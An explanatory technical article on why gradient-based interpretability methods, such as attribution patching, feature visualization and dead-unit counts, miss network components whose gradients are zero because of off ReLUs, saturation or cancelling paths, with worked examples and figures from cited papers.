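# Dead units, saturation and zero gradients: what gradient-based analysis of neural networks misses

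## What a gradient measures and when it is zero

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its gradient is the rate at which an output changes when an input, an internal value or a weight changes by a very small amount. A training algorithm computes a gradient for every weight, moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. Researchers also use gradients to study trained networks, because one gradient calculation covers every pixel of an image, or every component inside a language model, at once. This lets them guess which pixels or components matter with very little computation.

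A part's gradient gives only a guess at how much the part matters to an output, because a part can matter even when a small change to it leaves the output the same. Where the network is locally flat, the gradient is zero. A method that scores parts by their gradient then gives a score of zero, and a method that searches along the gradient has no direction to follow, even if a larger change would change the output a lot.

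### Units and the backward pass

The basic part of a network is the unit, or neuron. It adds a constant to a weighted sum of its inputs to get its pre-activation, z. A fixed nonlinear function turns z into the unit's activation, a, which is all that later units receive from it. In image networks, a channel applies one set of weights at every position of the image, and "unit" here also refers to channels.

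The ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), is the most popular nonlinear function, according to *Multilayer Perceptrons*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*. Its slope is 1 for positive z and 0 for negative z, so it either passes a signal on unchanged or blocks it. Older networks typically used the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Its slope, σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), peaks at 0.25 when z = 0 and shrinks towards zero as z moves away from 0 in either direction.

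Softmax turns a list of scores o₁, …, o_q, known as logits, into probabilities p_j = exp(o_j) / Σ_k exp(o_k). Language models use it at the output to give every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability. They also use it inside attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, to divide a head's attention among the tokens. With only two options, the probability of each is the sigmoid of its score minus the other's, so softmax also flattens out when the two scores are far apart.

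Software computes gradients with the chain rule, working backwards from the output. If an input x feeds a unit and the unit feeds an output M, then

dM/dx = (dM/da) × (da/dz) × (dz/dx).

A real network has many routes from x to M. The full gradient is the sum, over all routes, of the product of the local slopes along each one. If one slope on a route is zero, that route contributes nothing, however large its other slopes are, but routes that don't include that slope are unaffected.

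Multiplying many small factors can also bring a route's contribution to the gradient close to zero. The derivative of a sigmoid is at most 0.25, so ten sigmoid layers multiply a route's contribution by at most about one millionth, before counting the weights. Very small weights have a similar effect. *Numerical Stability and Initialization*, another chapter of the textbook, describes a network with ten hidden layers and very small starting weights that was still at 10% accuracy, the level of random guessing, after ten passes through its training data.

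### What people use gradients for

Feature visualization is the search for an input that strongly activates a chosen unit. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal *Distill*, describes starting from an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels according to how the unit's activation depends on each one. Adversarial search uses the same procedure, usually starting from an ordinary input, to find a change that makes the model fail. The *Distill* article reports that, without extra constraints, feature visualization tends to produce noisy patterns that seem closely related to adversarial examples.

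Attribution keeps the input fixed and divides up the credit for the output. The simplest version takes the gradient for each input feature as its score, and a common variant multiplies the gradient by the feature's value. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe both as first-order Taylor terms, meaning that both treat the model as a straight line around one point. A feature can therefore change the prediction substantially and still get a score near zero. (Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a reference input, is one attempt at a repair.)

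For components inside a model there is a more direct test, activation patching. Take two prompts that differ in one detail, say in which of two people hands over a bag. Run the model on both, copy one component's activation from one run into the other, and see how far the answer moves. Write a for the component's activation in the run under study, a + d for its value in the other run, and M for the number that measures the answer, often the difference between two logits. The effect of the patch is

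M(a + d) − M(a).

This measures the effect of an actual intervention, but every component needs its own run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching instead estimates each result by multiplying the gradient of M at a by d. Activations are usually lists of numbers, so the multiplication is done entry by entry and the products are added up. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for all components.

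Nanda's *Attribution Patching*, which introduced the technique, presents it as a way to shortlist components for more rigorous tests, and argues that for this purpose false negatives matter far more than false positives. That seems right, because running the real patch will rule out a component shortlisted by mistake, but nobody will run it on a component that was left off. The general accuracy of the estimate is still unsettled, and *Whose Effect Is It?* (November 2026) calls the adequacy of the first-order approximation an open problem.

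### A slope is not an effect

The function f(x) = x + 10·ReLU(x − 3) has slope 1 at x = 1, where the ReLU is off. Moving to x = 5 is a step of 4, so multiplying slope by step predicts a change of 4. The actual change is f(5) − f(1) = 25 − 1 = 24. The missing 20 comes entirely from the ReLU, which has no influence at x = 1 but switches on at x = 3.

The gradient at x = 1 correctly gives the function's rate of change there, and it exactly predicts the effect of any move that stops at or before 3. But the function f(x) = x has the same value and slope at x = 1, so no calculation that uses only those two numbers can tell the two functions apart.

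In the other direction, the estimate overshoots. The slope at x = 5 is 11, so the estimated change from moving back to 1 is −44, while the true change is −24, but it does flag the component as important. The direction matters in practice because people patch both ways. Nanda copies activations from the clean prompt (the one with the behaviour of interest) into a corrupted one and takes the gradient on the corrupted prompt, while Kramár and colleagues do the reverse. If a unit is off in one run and on in the other, one method can miss it while the other detects it.

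### Five ways to lose a gradient

1. A unit is off. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) gives a minimal case, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) at the point (0, 0). The pre-activation is −2, the output is 0, and the gradient is zero for both inputs, though raising x₁ to 3 would lift the output to 1. A unit that is off on the input under study is *inactive*; one that stays off across a whole stated dataset is *dead*. (Usage varies. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024) applies "inactive" to a neuron that outputs zero on the entire training set, and "dead" to one that becomes so during training and remains so.)

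2. A function is saturated: it has already moved most of the way and gone flat. The sigmoid at z = 10 has a slope of about 0.000045. Slope times step predicts that moving z back to 0 lowers the output by 0.00045, and the real drop is 0.5, about a thousand times more.

3. Paths cancel. The function x − tanh(x) has two routes from x to the output, and at x = 0 their slopes are +1 and −1, which add up to nothing. At x = 4 the tanh route has levelled off, the other has not, and the output has risen by 3. Each route has a healthy gradient, and only the sum is zero.

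4. The metric is at its minimum. Suppose M measures how far the model's output has moved from its original output. Before anyone changes anything, M is zero and cannot go lower, so a smooth M is flat there in every direction. Every component then gets a gradient of zero, including the ones that run the whole behaviour.

5. The computation contains a discrete step. A classifier's error count is the textbook example. As *Softmax Regression* puts it, the error is a step function of the margin between the right class and its nearest rival, with a derivative of zero wherever the derivative exists. Picking the single most likely token is a step of the same sort. Some operations at least fail loudly: under the rules in PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics*, the software raises an error if a gradient has to pass through an operation whose output is random. A step returns its zero without complaint.

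An off unit can be what makes a network's output saturate. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) uses the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2, the ReLU's pre-activation is −1, so the unit is off and the output is at its maximum.

It also matters whether the zero is exact. When a ReLU is off, its slope is exactly zero throughout a region, and so are its higher derivatives, so computing them at the same point doesn't help. A saturated sigmoid has a tiny slope with the correct sign. A search can scale that slope up and keep moving, but a ranking by gradient size still places the component at the bottom. Rounding can turn the tiny slope into an exact zero. In standard 32-bit floating point, σ(20) rounds to 1, so σ(1 − σ) is computed as 0, although the true slope is about two billionths.

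Exact zeros also make the error harder to estimate. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) score the reliability of attribution patching by dividing a curvature term by the first-order estimate. When that estimate is exactly zero, the ratio is undefined, and they set it to infinity by convention so that their procedure flags the component for correction.

### The two gradients of an off unit

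When a ReLU unit is off, the gradient of the network's output with respect to the unit's pre-activation is zero, but the gradient with respect to its activation is usually nonzero. Whether a method can detect the unit therefore depends on which gradient it uses.

Suppose a ReLU unit has pre-activation z = −2, so its activation is a = 0, and the rest of the network computes M = 5a. The gradient of M with respect to the *activation* is 5, because it depends only on the computation after the ReLU. The gradient with respect to the *pre-activation* is 5 times the ReLU's slope at −2, which is 5 × 0 = 0. The input and earlier layers affect this unit only through z, so the gradient passed back to them through this unit is also zero.

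Now bring in a second input on which the same unit has z = 3 and a = 3.

| Calculation at the first input | Result |
|---|---|
| Activation patching, a from 0 to 3 | 15 |
| Gradient for the activation × change in activation | 5 × 3 = 15 |
| Gradient for the pre-activation × change in pre-activation | 0 × 5 = 0 |
| Gradient for the activation × activation | 5 × 0 = 0 |

Attribution patching on the activation gives exactly the right answer here because everything after the unit is linear. Applied one step earlier, to the pre-activation, it gives zero. Gradient times activation also gives zero, but there the gradient is nonzero and the activation is zero.

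That last zero is correct if the question is what would change if the unit were set to zero. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) notes that gradient times input approximates the effect of setting the input to zero, and the same reading works for an activation. An off unit is already at zero, so setting it to zero changes nothing. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) takes this view. Under its scoring rule, a unit with zero output cannot receive any relevance, and two strongly active inputs get none through it either, on the grounds that later layers receive nothing from the unit.

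*Not Just a Black Box* argues, by contrast, that a ReLU that does not fire can still carry information. If a unit would have ruled out an answer by firing, its not firing is part of why the network gave that answer. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the first compares the present state with the unit at zero, while the second compares it with the unit as it would be on some reference input. Errors arise when someone computes the first comparison and interprets it as the second.

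### The slope at exactly zero

At z = 0 the ReLU has a corner, where any slope from 0 to 1 is mathematically valid. TensorFlow, PyTorch and JAX, three widely used software libraries, all use 0, so they treat a unit at exactly z = 0 as off. PyTorch follows a general rule for corners of convex functions, which is to use the valid slope closest to 0. JAX's documentation simply states the value.

Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021) found in *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* that rounding can make a pre-activation exactly zero, which in theory should almost never happen. They trained two copies of a small digit-recognition network from the same starting weights on the same data in the same order, setting ReLU's slope at zero to 0 in one copy and 1 in the other. The copies stayed identical until step 65, when a pre-activation came out as exactly zero, and then they diverged.

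They also drew 1,000 random sets of weights for a network with three hidden layers and checked whether the convention changed any gradient across the whole dataset. It did for every set in 16-bit arithmetic, 40% in 32-bit and none in 64-bit. A set counted as affected if even one batch of images was, and in 32-bit arithmetic such batches were rare. For most analyses the convention matters little. It is worth checking in low precision, or when the input is all zeros and the units have no added constant, which puts every pre-activation exactly at the corner.

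### The gradient at the output

Cross-entropy is the standard training loss for classifiers and language models. If c is the correct class, the loss is L = −log p_c. Putting in the softmax formula gives

L = log Σ_k exp(o_k) − o_c.

Differentiate with respect to one logit, o_j. The first term gives exp(o_j) / Σ_k exp(o_k), which is p_j again. The second gives −1 if j is the correct class and 0 otherwise. Write y for the list with a 1 in the correct place and 0 everywhere else, and the gradient for the logits is

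p − y,

the prediction minus the truth. *Softmax Regression* works through an example with logits 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3 for cat, chicken and dog. The probabilities are 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10, and if the picture shows a chicken the gradient is (0.21, −0.31, 0.10).

Backpropagation from the loss starts with the entries of p − y. Once the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.999, no entry is larger than 0.001 in size, and every component's gradient shrinks accordingly, even for the components that produced the confident answer. Gradients of a raw logit do not shrink for this reason, because the logit's derivative with respect to itself is always 1.

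The formula also holds when y is a full probability distribution instead of a single correct class. To measure how far a patch moves the model's output, an analyst may set y to the model's original output distribution. Before the patch, p equals y, so p − y is zero in every entry. Since p − y is the gradient at the logits, the gradient is also zero for every component in the network.

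## Units that never switch on

A dead unit is off for every input in a dataset, so no gradient passes through it. A score of zero for the unit is correct if no allowed input can switch it on. But if some rare input can, an analysis of the dataset has missed a working part of the network.

### How a ReLU unit dies

Take a unit with a single input x, which ranges from 0 to 1 in the training data, and pre-activation z = wx + b. The gradients of the training loss L for the weight w and the added constant b (the bias) are

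dL/dw = (dL/da) × ReLU′(z) × x and dL/db = (dL/da) × ReLU′(z),

averaged over a batch of examples. ReLU′(z) is the ReLU's slope, so an example that leaves the unit off adds nothing to either gradient.

Suppose w = 1 and b = 0, so the unit is on for every x above 0, and an unusual batch gives gradients of 3 for w and 4 for b. Training subtracts the gradient times a number called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new values are w = 0.7 and b = −0.4. The unit is now on only for x above about 0.57, but examples in that range still produce gradients that can move it back. With a learning rate of 0.5, the new values are w = −0.5 and b = −2. Then z is −2 or lower for every example, so both gradients are zero in every later batch.

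*Deep Learning Activation Functions* (2024) says that high learning rates and large negative biases make dead units more likely. *Synaptic Stripping* (2023) describes another cause, in which all of a unit's inputs are positive and all of its weights are negative. This can easily happen deep in a ReLU network, where a unit's inputs are the outputs of other ReLUs and so are never negative. Negative weights are then enough to keep the unit off, unless its bias is positive.

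A unit's weights can still change when their gradient is zero. Many training algorithms use momentum, which keeps a weight moving for a while after its gradient vanishes, and many use weight decay, which shrinks weights a little at every step. If a unit has negative weights and a positive bias, shrinking only the weights can eventually bring z back above zero.

### How a dead unit revives

A unit can also revive without any change to its own weights. Suppose a second-layer unit has pre-activation z = h − 1, where h is the output of a first-layer unit and never exceeds 0.8, so the second-layer unit is always off. But h also feeds other second-layer units, and gradients through those units keep training the first layer. If training raises the maximum of h to 1.5, z reaches 0.5 and the dead unit starts to fire and receive gradients again. A unit whose inputs are the raw training data can't revive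 this way, because the data don't change.

*Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) works through a toy model in which a ReLU unit turns off and later turns back on. It reports that units are often dead at individual training steps but rarely stay dead throughout training.

Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, measured both deaths and revivals in a six-layer language model with 32,768 ReLU units per layer. They counted a unit as unused if it never fired in a batch of 8,192 tokens. In the last layer, 12.5% of the units were silent in the first batch. During training, 12.2% of the layer's units switched on, so nearly all of the silent ones revived, and only 3.8% switched off. In the first layer, by contrast, the share of units that fired fell from 97% in the first batch to about 13% at the end.

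Wild and Anderson doubt the usual explanation, that units die by accident when an outlying batch pushes them too far. They argue that accidental deaths should be spread over training or follow the learning rate, yet few units switched off in the first 8,000 steps, when the rate was highest, and many did soon after. This timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because the first 5,000 of those steps were a warm-up with a lower rate. Also, if the later decay ran over the full million steps, the rate was still within about 1% of its peak at step 50,000, so most of the deaths happened while it was high. But the number of units in use had levelled off by step 50,000, which a steady stream of accidents wouldn't explain.

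They also tested whether the model needed the silent units. At step 50,000 they took one batch and permanently set to zero every unit that hadn't fired in it, about 30% of the total. Accuracy over the remaining 95% of training showed no statistical difference, whereas removing the same share of units at random made performance collapse. The model could therefore do without the silent units on average, but some of them may still matter on rare inputs. The test can't rule this out, because a unit that fires once in a million tokens would hardly affect average accuracy.

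### Smooth activation functions

Many recent language models use smoother functions instead of the ReLU. Two common ones are

GELU(z) = z × Φ(z) and SiLU(z) = z × σ(z),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random number is below z, and σ is the sigmoid. Both are close to z for large positive z and close to 0 for large negative z, but neither is exactly flat on the negative side. At z = −5, GELU's slope is about −0.000007 and SiLU's is about −0.027. The weights of a unit far on the negative side therefore still receive gradients, but *Maxwell's Demon at Work* points out that very small gradients make recovery difficult too.

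GELU and SiLU both dip below zero before they rise, with their lowest points near z = −0.75 and z = −1.28 respectively. To the left of the lowest point the slope is negative, so a small increase in z lowers the output, although a large enough one raises it. Moving a SiLU unit from z = −5 to z = 5 raises its output by 5, but multiplying the slope at −5 by the size of the step predicts a fall of about 0.27. A search that follows the slope to increase the output from z = −5 therefore lowers z, moving it away from the region where the unit fires.

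Smooth functions also make dead units harder to define. For *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026), Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues trained ReLU and SiLU versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 5,632 units in each feed-forward layer (the part of a language model that processes each token separately). On an average token, 911 units per layer had a nonzero output in the ReLU version, compared with all 5,632 in the SiLU version. If "dead" means "always exactly zero", the SiLU model has no dead units, so an analyst has to choose a threshold for how close to zero counts as dead.

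Units in smooth networks can still become useless in a similar way. Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Aurora*, traced one cause to Muon, a training algorithm that several recent language models use. Muon takes the gradients for a whole matrix of weights and evens out their strength across the matrix's main directions. It doesn't even out the rows, each of which holds one unit's incoming weights. A unit with persistently small gradients can therefore keep getting small updates and stop contributing to the output. When Dewulf and colleagues also made the rows of the update equal in size, the dead units disappeared in all their experiments.

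### Counts in trained models

*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) covers the largest set of models, the OPT family of ReLU language models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) counts dead units in three vision transformers, which use the same basic design as language models, and in three convolutional image networks. The table also includes the figures from the other papers above.

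| Model | Share dead | Part of the model | Test for "dead" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 66 billion parameters (Voita and colleagues) | over 70% | some layers in the first half | zero on over 20 million tokens |
| Six-layer ReLU model (Wild and Anderson) | 87% and 4% | first and last layer | zero on 8,192 tokens |
| 1.5-billion-parameter ReLU model trained with an activation penalty (Cetin and colleagues) | over 30% | average over layers | zero for one training step, about 1 million tokens |
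| Rnj-1 (Dewulf and colleagues) | 1.1% (5,633 of 524,288) | all feed-forward layers | small gradients and small activations |
| Laguna-XS.2 (Dewulf and colleagues) | 28.6% (2,341 of 8,192) | first layer | small gradients and small activations |
| Vision transformers ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/32 (Oikarinen and Weng) | 5.3% and 6.6% | last block | maximum activation below 0.01 on the test images |
| Vision transformer ViT-L/16 (Oikarinen and Weng) | 100% | last block | maximum activation below 0.01 on the test images |
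| Three convolutional networks (Oikarinen and Weng) | 0% | second-to-last layer | maximum activation below 0.01 on the test images |

In the OPT models, the dead units were all in the first half of the network, and larger models had more of them. The living units in the same layers fired rarely, and many detected particular words. The largest model had 5,351 units that responded to only one to five tokens, usually variants of one word, such as "weather" and "Weather". Voita and colleagues also noticed units that fired only at the first few positions of a text. An analyst who discards those positions would count such units as dead.

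Cetin and colleagues trained a model with L1 regularization, a penalty that adds the average size of the activations to the training loss. The penalty pushes down the activation of any unit that is on. Once a unit is off for all the data, the ReLU blocks the penalty's gradient, but it also blocks any gradient that could switch the unit back on. The paper describes over 30% of the units as permanently inactive, although its test covers only one training step at a time. Average accuracy on seven tasks was only slightly lower with the penalty, at 46.2% against 46.4% without it. Mixing 10% random noise into the relevant weights of dead units after every step prevented nearly all of the deaths, and accuracy rose to 46.6%.

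Dewulf and colleagues had only the finished models for Rnj-1 and Laguna-XS.2, so they froze the weights and accumulated gradients on new text. They counted a unit as dead if its share of a Muon update would be under 1% of the average and its typical activation was under 5% of the layer's median. They chose these thresholds because they had worked on their own models, and they call the results preliminary. Over 99% of the dead units in Rnj-1 were the same across four datasets of web text, code and mathematics, which they take as a sign that the units contribute little to the network in general. This overlap makes it unlikely that the units specialize in, say, code, but they could still respond to something rare in all four datasets. Because small gradients are part of the definition, the count isn't evidence that units with small gradients are unimportant.

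To check whether the 100% figure for ViT-L/16 was a measurement error, Oikarinen and Weng deleted the model's last block. Classification accuracy did not change.

These percentages aren't directly comparable. Some describe a model's worst layer and others a whole model, so we can't conclude from Laguna-XS.2's 28.6% and Rnj-1's 1.1% that one training run left more units dead than the other. In Rnj-1, too, the dead units were concentrated in the early layers, and after layer ten they made up less than 0.1% of each layer. The thresholds also differ, so a unit whose activation peaks at 0.005 counts as dead under the vision-transformer test but not under the OPT test.

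Sample size can matter even more. In the fifth layer of the model that Wild and Anderson trained, about 49% of the units were silent over an average sequence of 512 tokens, but only 14% were silent over the batch of 8,192. In the first layer, the share fell only from 88% to 87%. The fifth layer evidently has many units that fire rarely, while most of the silent units in the first layer would fire only in a much larger sample, if at all.

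### Dead on the data or provably dead

Voita and colleagues recognize that their dead units might be unable to fire or might respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample. They say the distinction doesn't matter for their argument that early layers assign units to specific patterns, but it does matter for anyone who wants to ignore or remove the units. If tokens were independent draws, a unit that fires on one token in 100 million would have an 82% chance of staying silent through a sample of 20 million, even though it would fire about ten times in every billion tokens.

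Setting the unit's activation by hand would show what the unit does when it is on, but not whether any input switches it on. One input that activates the unit is enough to show that it can fire, but showing that it can't requires a proof that its pre-activation is zero or less for every allowed input.

Whether a unit is provably dead depends on the range of inputs allowed. For example, the pre-activation of ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 3) is highest when x₁ is as large as possible and x₂ is as small as possible. If both inputs must lie between 0 and 1, the maximum is 1 − 0 − 3 = −2, so the unit is provably dead. If they can range from 0 to 5, the maximum is 5 − 0 − 3 = 2, and the unit fires at (5, 0). On a dataset where both inputs stay between 0 and 1, the unit is silent whichever range is allowed.

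Interval bound propagation extends the same calculation to deeper layers. It starts with the lowest and highest value of each input. The upper bound on a unit's pre-activation is the sum of each positive weight times its input's highest value, each negative weight times its input's lowest value, and the bias. Swapping highest and lowest gives the lower bound. Applying the ReLU to both bounds gives the input ranges for the next layer. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes this procedure. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) classifies a unit as inactive if its upper bound is at or below zero, active if its lower bound is above zero, and undecided otherwise.

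An undecided unit may still be dead, because the bounds can be too loose. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, two first-layer units have outputs h₁ and h₂ that both equal ReLU(x), and a second-layer unit has z = h₁ − h₂ − 0.5. Since h₁ and h₂ are always equal, z is always −0.5. But interval arithmetic bounds h₁ and h₂ separately, so it combines the maximum of h₁, which is 1, with the minimum of h₂, which is 0, and gives z an upper bound of 0.5.

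Mixed-integer programming removes this slack. It describes the network exactly with linear equations and inequalities plus one on/off variable s for each ReLU. For a unit with pre-activation z and activation a, the conditions are

z = a − c, 0 ≤ a ≤ Ms, 0 ≤ c ≤ M(1 − s), and s = 0 or 1,

where M is a number larger than a or c can ever be. If s = 1, then c = 0 and a = z, so the unit is on. If s = 0, then a = 0 and z = −c, so it is off. A solver then looks for the allowed input that gives the target unit its highest z. In the example, both first-layer units have to use the same x, so the solver finds the true maximum of −0.5. When the maximum is positive, the solver returns an input that makes the unit fire.

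Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam (2020), in *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks*, used this method to remove units without changing a network's output for any allowed input. They call a provably dead unit *stably inactive*, a term they credit to earlier verification research. Their networks recognized handwritten digits and had two hidden layers of up to 100 units each. The allowed inputs were all images with pixel values between 0 and 1, including pure static. In networks trained without a penalty on the weights, they couldn't remove any units. With a mild penalty, they removed an average of about 19 of the 100 units in the first layer and 11 of the 100 in the second, and accuracy was slightly higher than without the penalty (98.14% against 98.00%). These totals can include a few always-on units that the method merged into others.

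### How far the proofs scale

*Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (Serra, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) replaced the 2020 method's separate problems for each unit with a single problem. The new method first ran the training set through the network and set aside every unit that was on for some images and off for others. A solver then looked for an input that would put as many of the remaining units as possible into a state they hadn't yet been in. It repeated this until it could prove that no such input existed. Any unit that had not been seen in both states was then provably always on or always off. On small colour photographs, this was typically 183 times faster than the earlier method. It handled networks with two layers of 800 units or five layers of 100, but according to the paper it is not applicable to very large networks.

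For larger networks, Serra and colleagues tried skipping the proof and relying on the training set instead. Only about 1% of the units that were always on or always off for the training images changed state on the test images. A unit that stays off throughout a dataset is therefore likely to stay off on similar data. The experiment didn't cover unusual inputs, which would be most likely to activate a rarely used unit.

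The main obstacle to larger proofs is the number of units that the bounds leave undecided. According to *Clip-and-Verify* (2025), the worst-case number of subproblems for a ReLU network grows like 2^U, where U is the number of undecided units. Ten more of them can therefore multiply the work by about a thousand. Researchers can reduce U by restricting inputs to a small region around one input, which tightens the bounds, but the proof then covers only that region. Rnj-1 has over 300 times as many units as the network with two layers of 800. Its units also use a smooth function, so a bound on z can at best show that the output stays close to zero.

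For many language models, there is a bound that takes much less compute, but it is very loose. These models rescale the list of d numbers entering each feed-forward layer so that its length is at most √d. A unit's pre-activation therefore can't exceed √d × ‖w‖ + b, where ‖w‖ is the length of the unit's list of weights, b is its bias, and both w and b include the layer's learned scale and shift. If that total is zero or less, no text can switch the unit on. But with d = 4,096 and ‖w‖ = 1, b would have to be −64 or lower, and in a model without biases or learned shifts, the bound can't show that a unit is dead unless its weights are all zero. None of the counts in the table is backed by a proof, so "dead" there means only that the unit stayed silent, or nearly silent, on the data.

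## Visualizing features that start switched off

Feature visualization builds an image for a unit step by step, following the unit's gradient. It can reach inputs that nobody collected, so it could help test a unit that stayed silent on a dataset. However, if the unit is off on the starting image, the gradient is zero.

### Why the search never starts

The standard procedure has four steps:

1. Fill an image with random noise.
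2. Run the network forward and record the target unit's activation, a = ReLU(z).
3. Run the network backward to find how a depends on each pixel.
4. Add a small multiple of that gradient to the image and go back to step 2.

The gradient for pixel xᵢ is ReLU′(z) × dz/dxᵢ. If the noise gives the target a pre-activation z of −2, then ReLU′(z) is 0, and so is the gradient for every pixel. Step 4 therefore adds nothing to the image, so the next forward pass gives −2 again. After 2,560 steps, the number used in *Feature Visualization*, the image is still the original noise.

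Other parts of the procedure can disguise this failure. Most people shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly before each forward pass, so that the result won't depend on an exact arrangement of pixels. If z is just below zero, one of these changes may switch the unit on and start the search. Many people also blur the image or penalize differences between neighbouring pixels. Both change the image even when the unit contributes no gradient, and the result can be a smooth grey picture that looks like something the unit responds to.

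Whether the search starts with a nonzero gradient also depends on what it maximizes. A channel has an activation at every position in the image, and a common objective is their sum. The gradient of this sum is zero only if the channel is off everywhere, whereas a search that maximizes the activation at a single position fails if the channel is off there. The class scores at the end of a classifier don't pass through a ReLU, so their gradient is rarely zero, although off units in earlier layers still block some of the paths the gradient takes back to the pixels.

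A bad picture can have several causes, so it can't identify the problem by itself. *Failure Modes*, the troubleshooting page for the visualization library Lucid, gives a wrong range of pixel values as the most common cause of failure. It also lists missing random shifts and targets placed right after a max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood. A zero gradient is easy to tell apart from these because the target's gradient is exactly zero at every pixel on the first step.

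### Starting somewhere else

The simplest remedy is to start again from a different noise image. This leaves the objective unchanged, but it works only if the unit responds to noise reasonably often. If one noise image in ten switches the unit on, 20 attempts will all fail about 12% of the time. If only one in a thousand does, they will all fail about 98% of the time, though the unit may still respond to real images.

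Starting from a dataset image that already activates the unit is more reliable. The search still maximizes the unit's activation, but the result depends on the starting image, so a unit that responds to both cats and cars will probably yield a cat if the search starts from a cat. *Feature Visualization* describes earlier researchers who used this effect deliberately, starting from varied images to show the different things a unit responds to. The method doesn't work for a unit that is dead on the dataset, because no image there activates it.

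Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, generated starting images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, steering the image generator by pushing its internal activations towards the target feature. They compared these images with random noise as starting points for six ordinary channels and six latents of a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active features). All twelve searches from noise ended in noise, while those from steered images led to things like leaves, feathers and wood grain.

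They attribute the failures to fine-grained patterns that activate the model but that people can't recognize. That fits the channels, but latents are off on most inputs, and a zero gradient would also leave a noisy image. Only a record of the activations could distinguish the two explanations. Steering doesn't help with dead features either, because its strength is proportional to the feature's highest activation on the training images, which is zero for a feature that never fired on them.

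The starting point matters for text as well. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) searched for prompts that activate latents in the language model Gemma 2 2B. For 50 mostly difficult latents, they ran a gradient-guided search three times from a fluent prompt and three times from random tokens. The fluent start did better in 62% of comparisons. Even runs from the same start reached widely different activations, with a median spread of 20% of the latent's highest activation on the dataset.

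Their own method, ADAPT, first extends many short prompts with likely tokens and keeps the ones with the highest activation. It uses gradients only after that, to guide changes to the prompts. It beat the plain gradient-guided search on 70.4% of 486 latents. A search like this can pass through regions where the gradient is useless, but it can't rank candidates if they all leave the latent at exactly zero.

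### Maximizing the pre-activation

An analyst can maximize z instead of a. The Lucid tutorial does this, with targets such as "mixed4a_pre_relu". The gradient of z doesn't include the target's own ReLU slope, so the search can move from z = −2. For a single position, if the unit can fire at all, the image that maximizes z also maximizes a.

For a whole channel, the two objectives can rank images differently. Suppose a channel has two positions, with pre-activations of 4 and −6 for image A and 0.5 and 0.5 for image B. The activations add up to 4 for A and 1 for B, but the pre-activations add up to −2 for A and 1 for B. Maximizing the pre-activation therefore favours B, which has a weak response at both positions, over A, which has a strong response at only one.

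A search on z can also return a picture for a unit that never fires. For example, the unit ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 3) is provably dead when both inputs are between 0 and 1. The search ends at (1, 0), the input that comes closest to activating the unit, but z is still −2 there. Searching on z also doesn't help if all the units that feed the target are off, because then dz/dxᵢ is zero too.

### Changing the ReLU's backward slope

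The remaining remedy leaves the forward pass unchanged but replaces the ReLU's slope in the backward pass with a substitute, called a surrogate gradient. Lucid has an override of this kind, and *Source code for visual.redirect_relu* documents a version for PyTorch. For each image, the code calculates the ordinary gradient through a layer of ReLUs and uses it if any of its entries is nonzero. If they are all zero, the code lets the gradient through the off units, but only where this would raise their pre-activations. After the first 16 iterations, it always uses the ordinary ReLU gradient.

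For a channel that is initially off at every position, this amounts to maximizing the pre-activation until some position switches on, then maximizing the activation. That avoids most of the bias towards weak responses everywhere. But if the channel is still off after 16 iterations, the image stops changing, as it would have without the override.

In *Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization*, Linse, Barth and Martinetz (2024) go further with a method called ProxyGrad. It gives every off unit in the network a small positive slope in the backward pass, at every step of the search. They motivate it with toy functions of an image whose pixels range from −1 (black) to 1 (white). Each function sums one term per pixel and is highest for an all-white image. Some of the terms use a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small slope s (0.1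 in the table) instead of setting them to zero.

| Term for a pixel x | Slope if x > 0 | Slope if x < 0 | What happens to a dark pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) | 1 | 0 | It never changes |
| Leaky(x) | 1 | 0.1 | It brightens, at a tenth of the speed until it passes 0 |
| Leaky(x) + Leaky(−0.2x) | 0.98 | −0.1 | It turns black |

In the first case, the gradient of the whole image isn't zero because the bright pixels still brighten, but the dark ones don't change. In the second, the search eventually succeeds, but patterns that start positive grow much faster than the rest. Linse and colleagues call this a race of patterns and expect it to get worse in deep networks. The third function has a local maximum at black. A black pixel scores only 0.1 and a white one 0.98, but any dark pixel moves towards black because the score rises in that direction.

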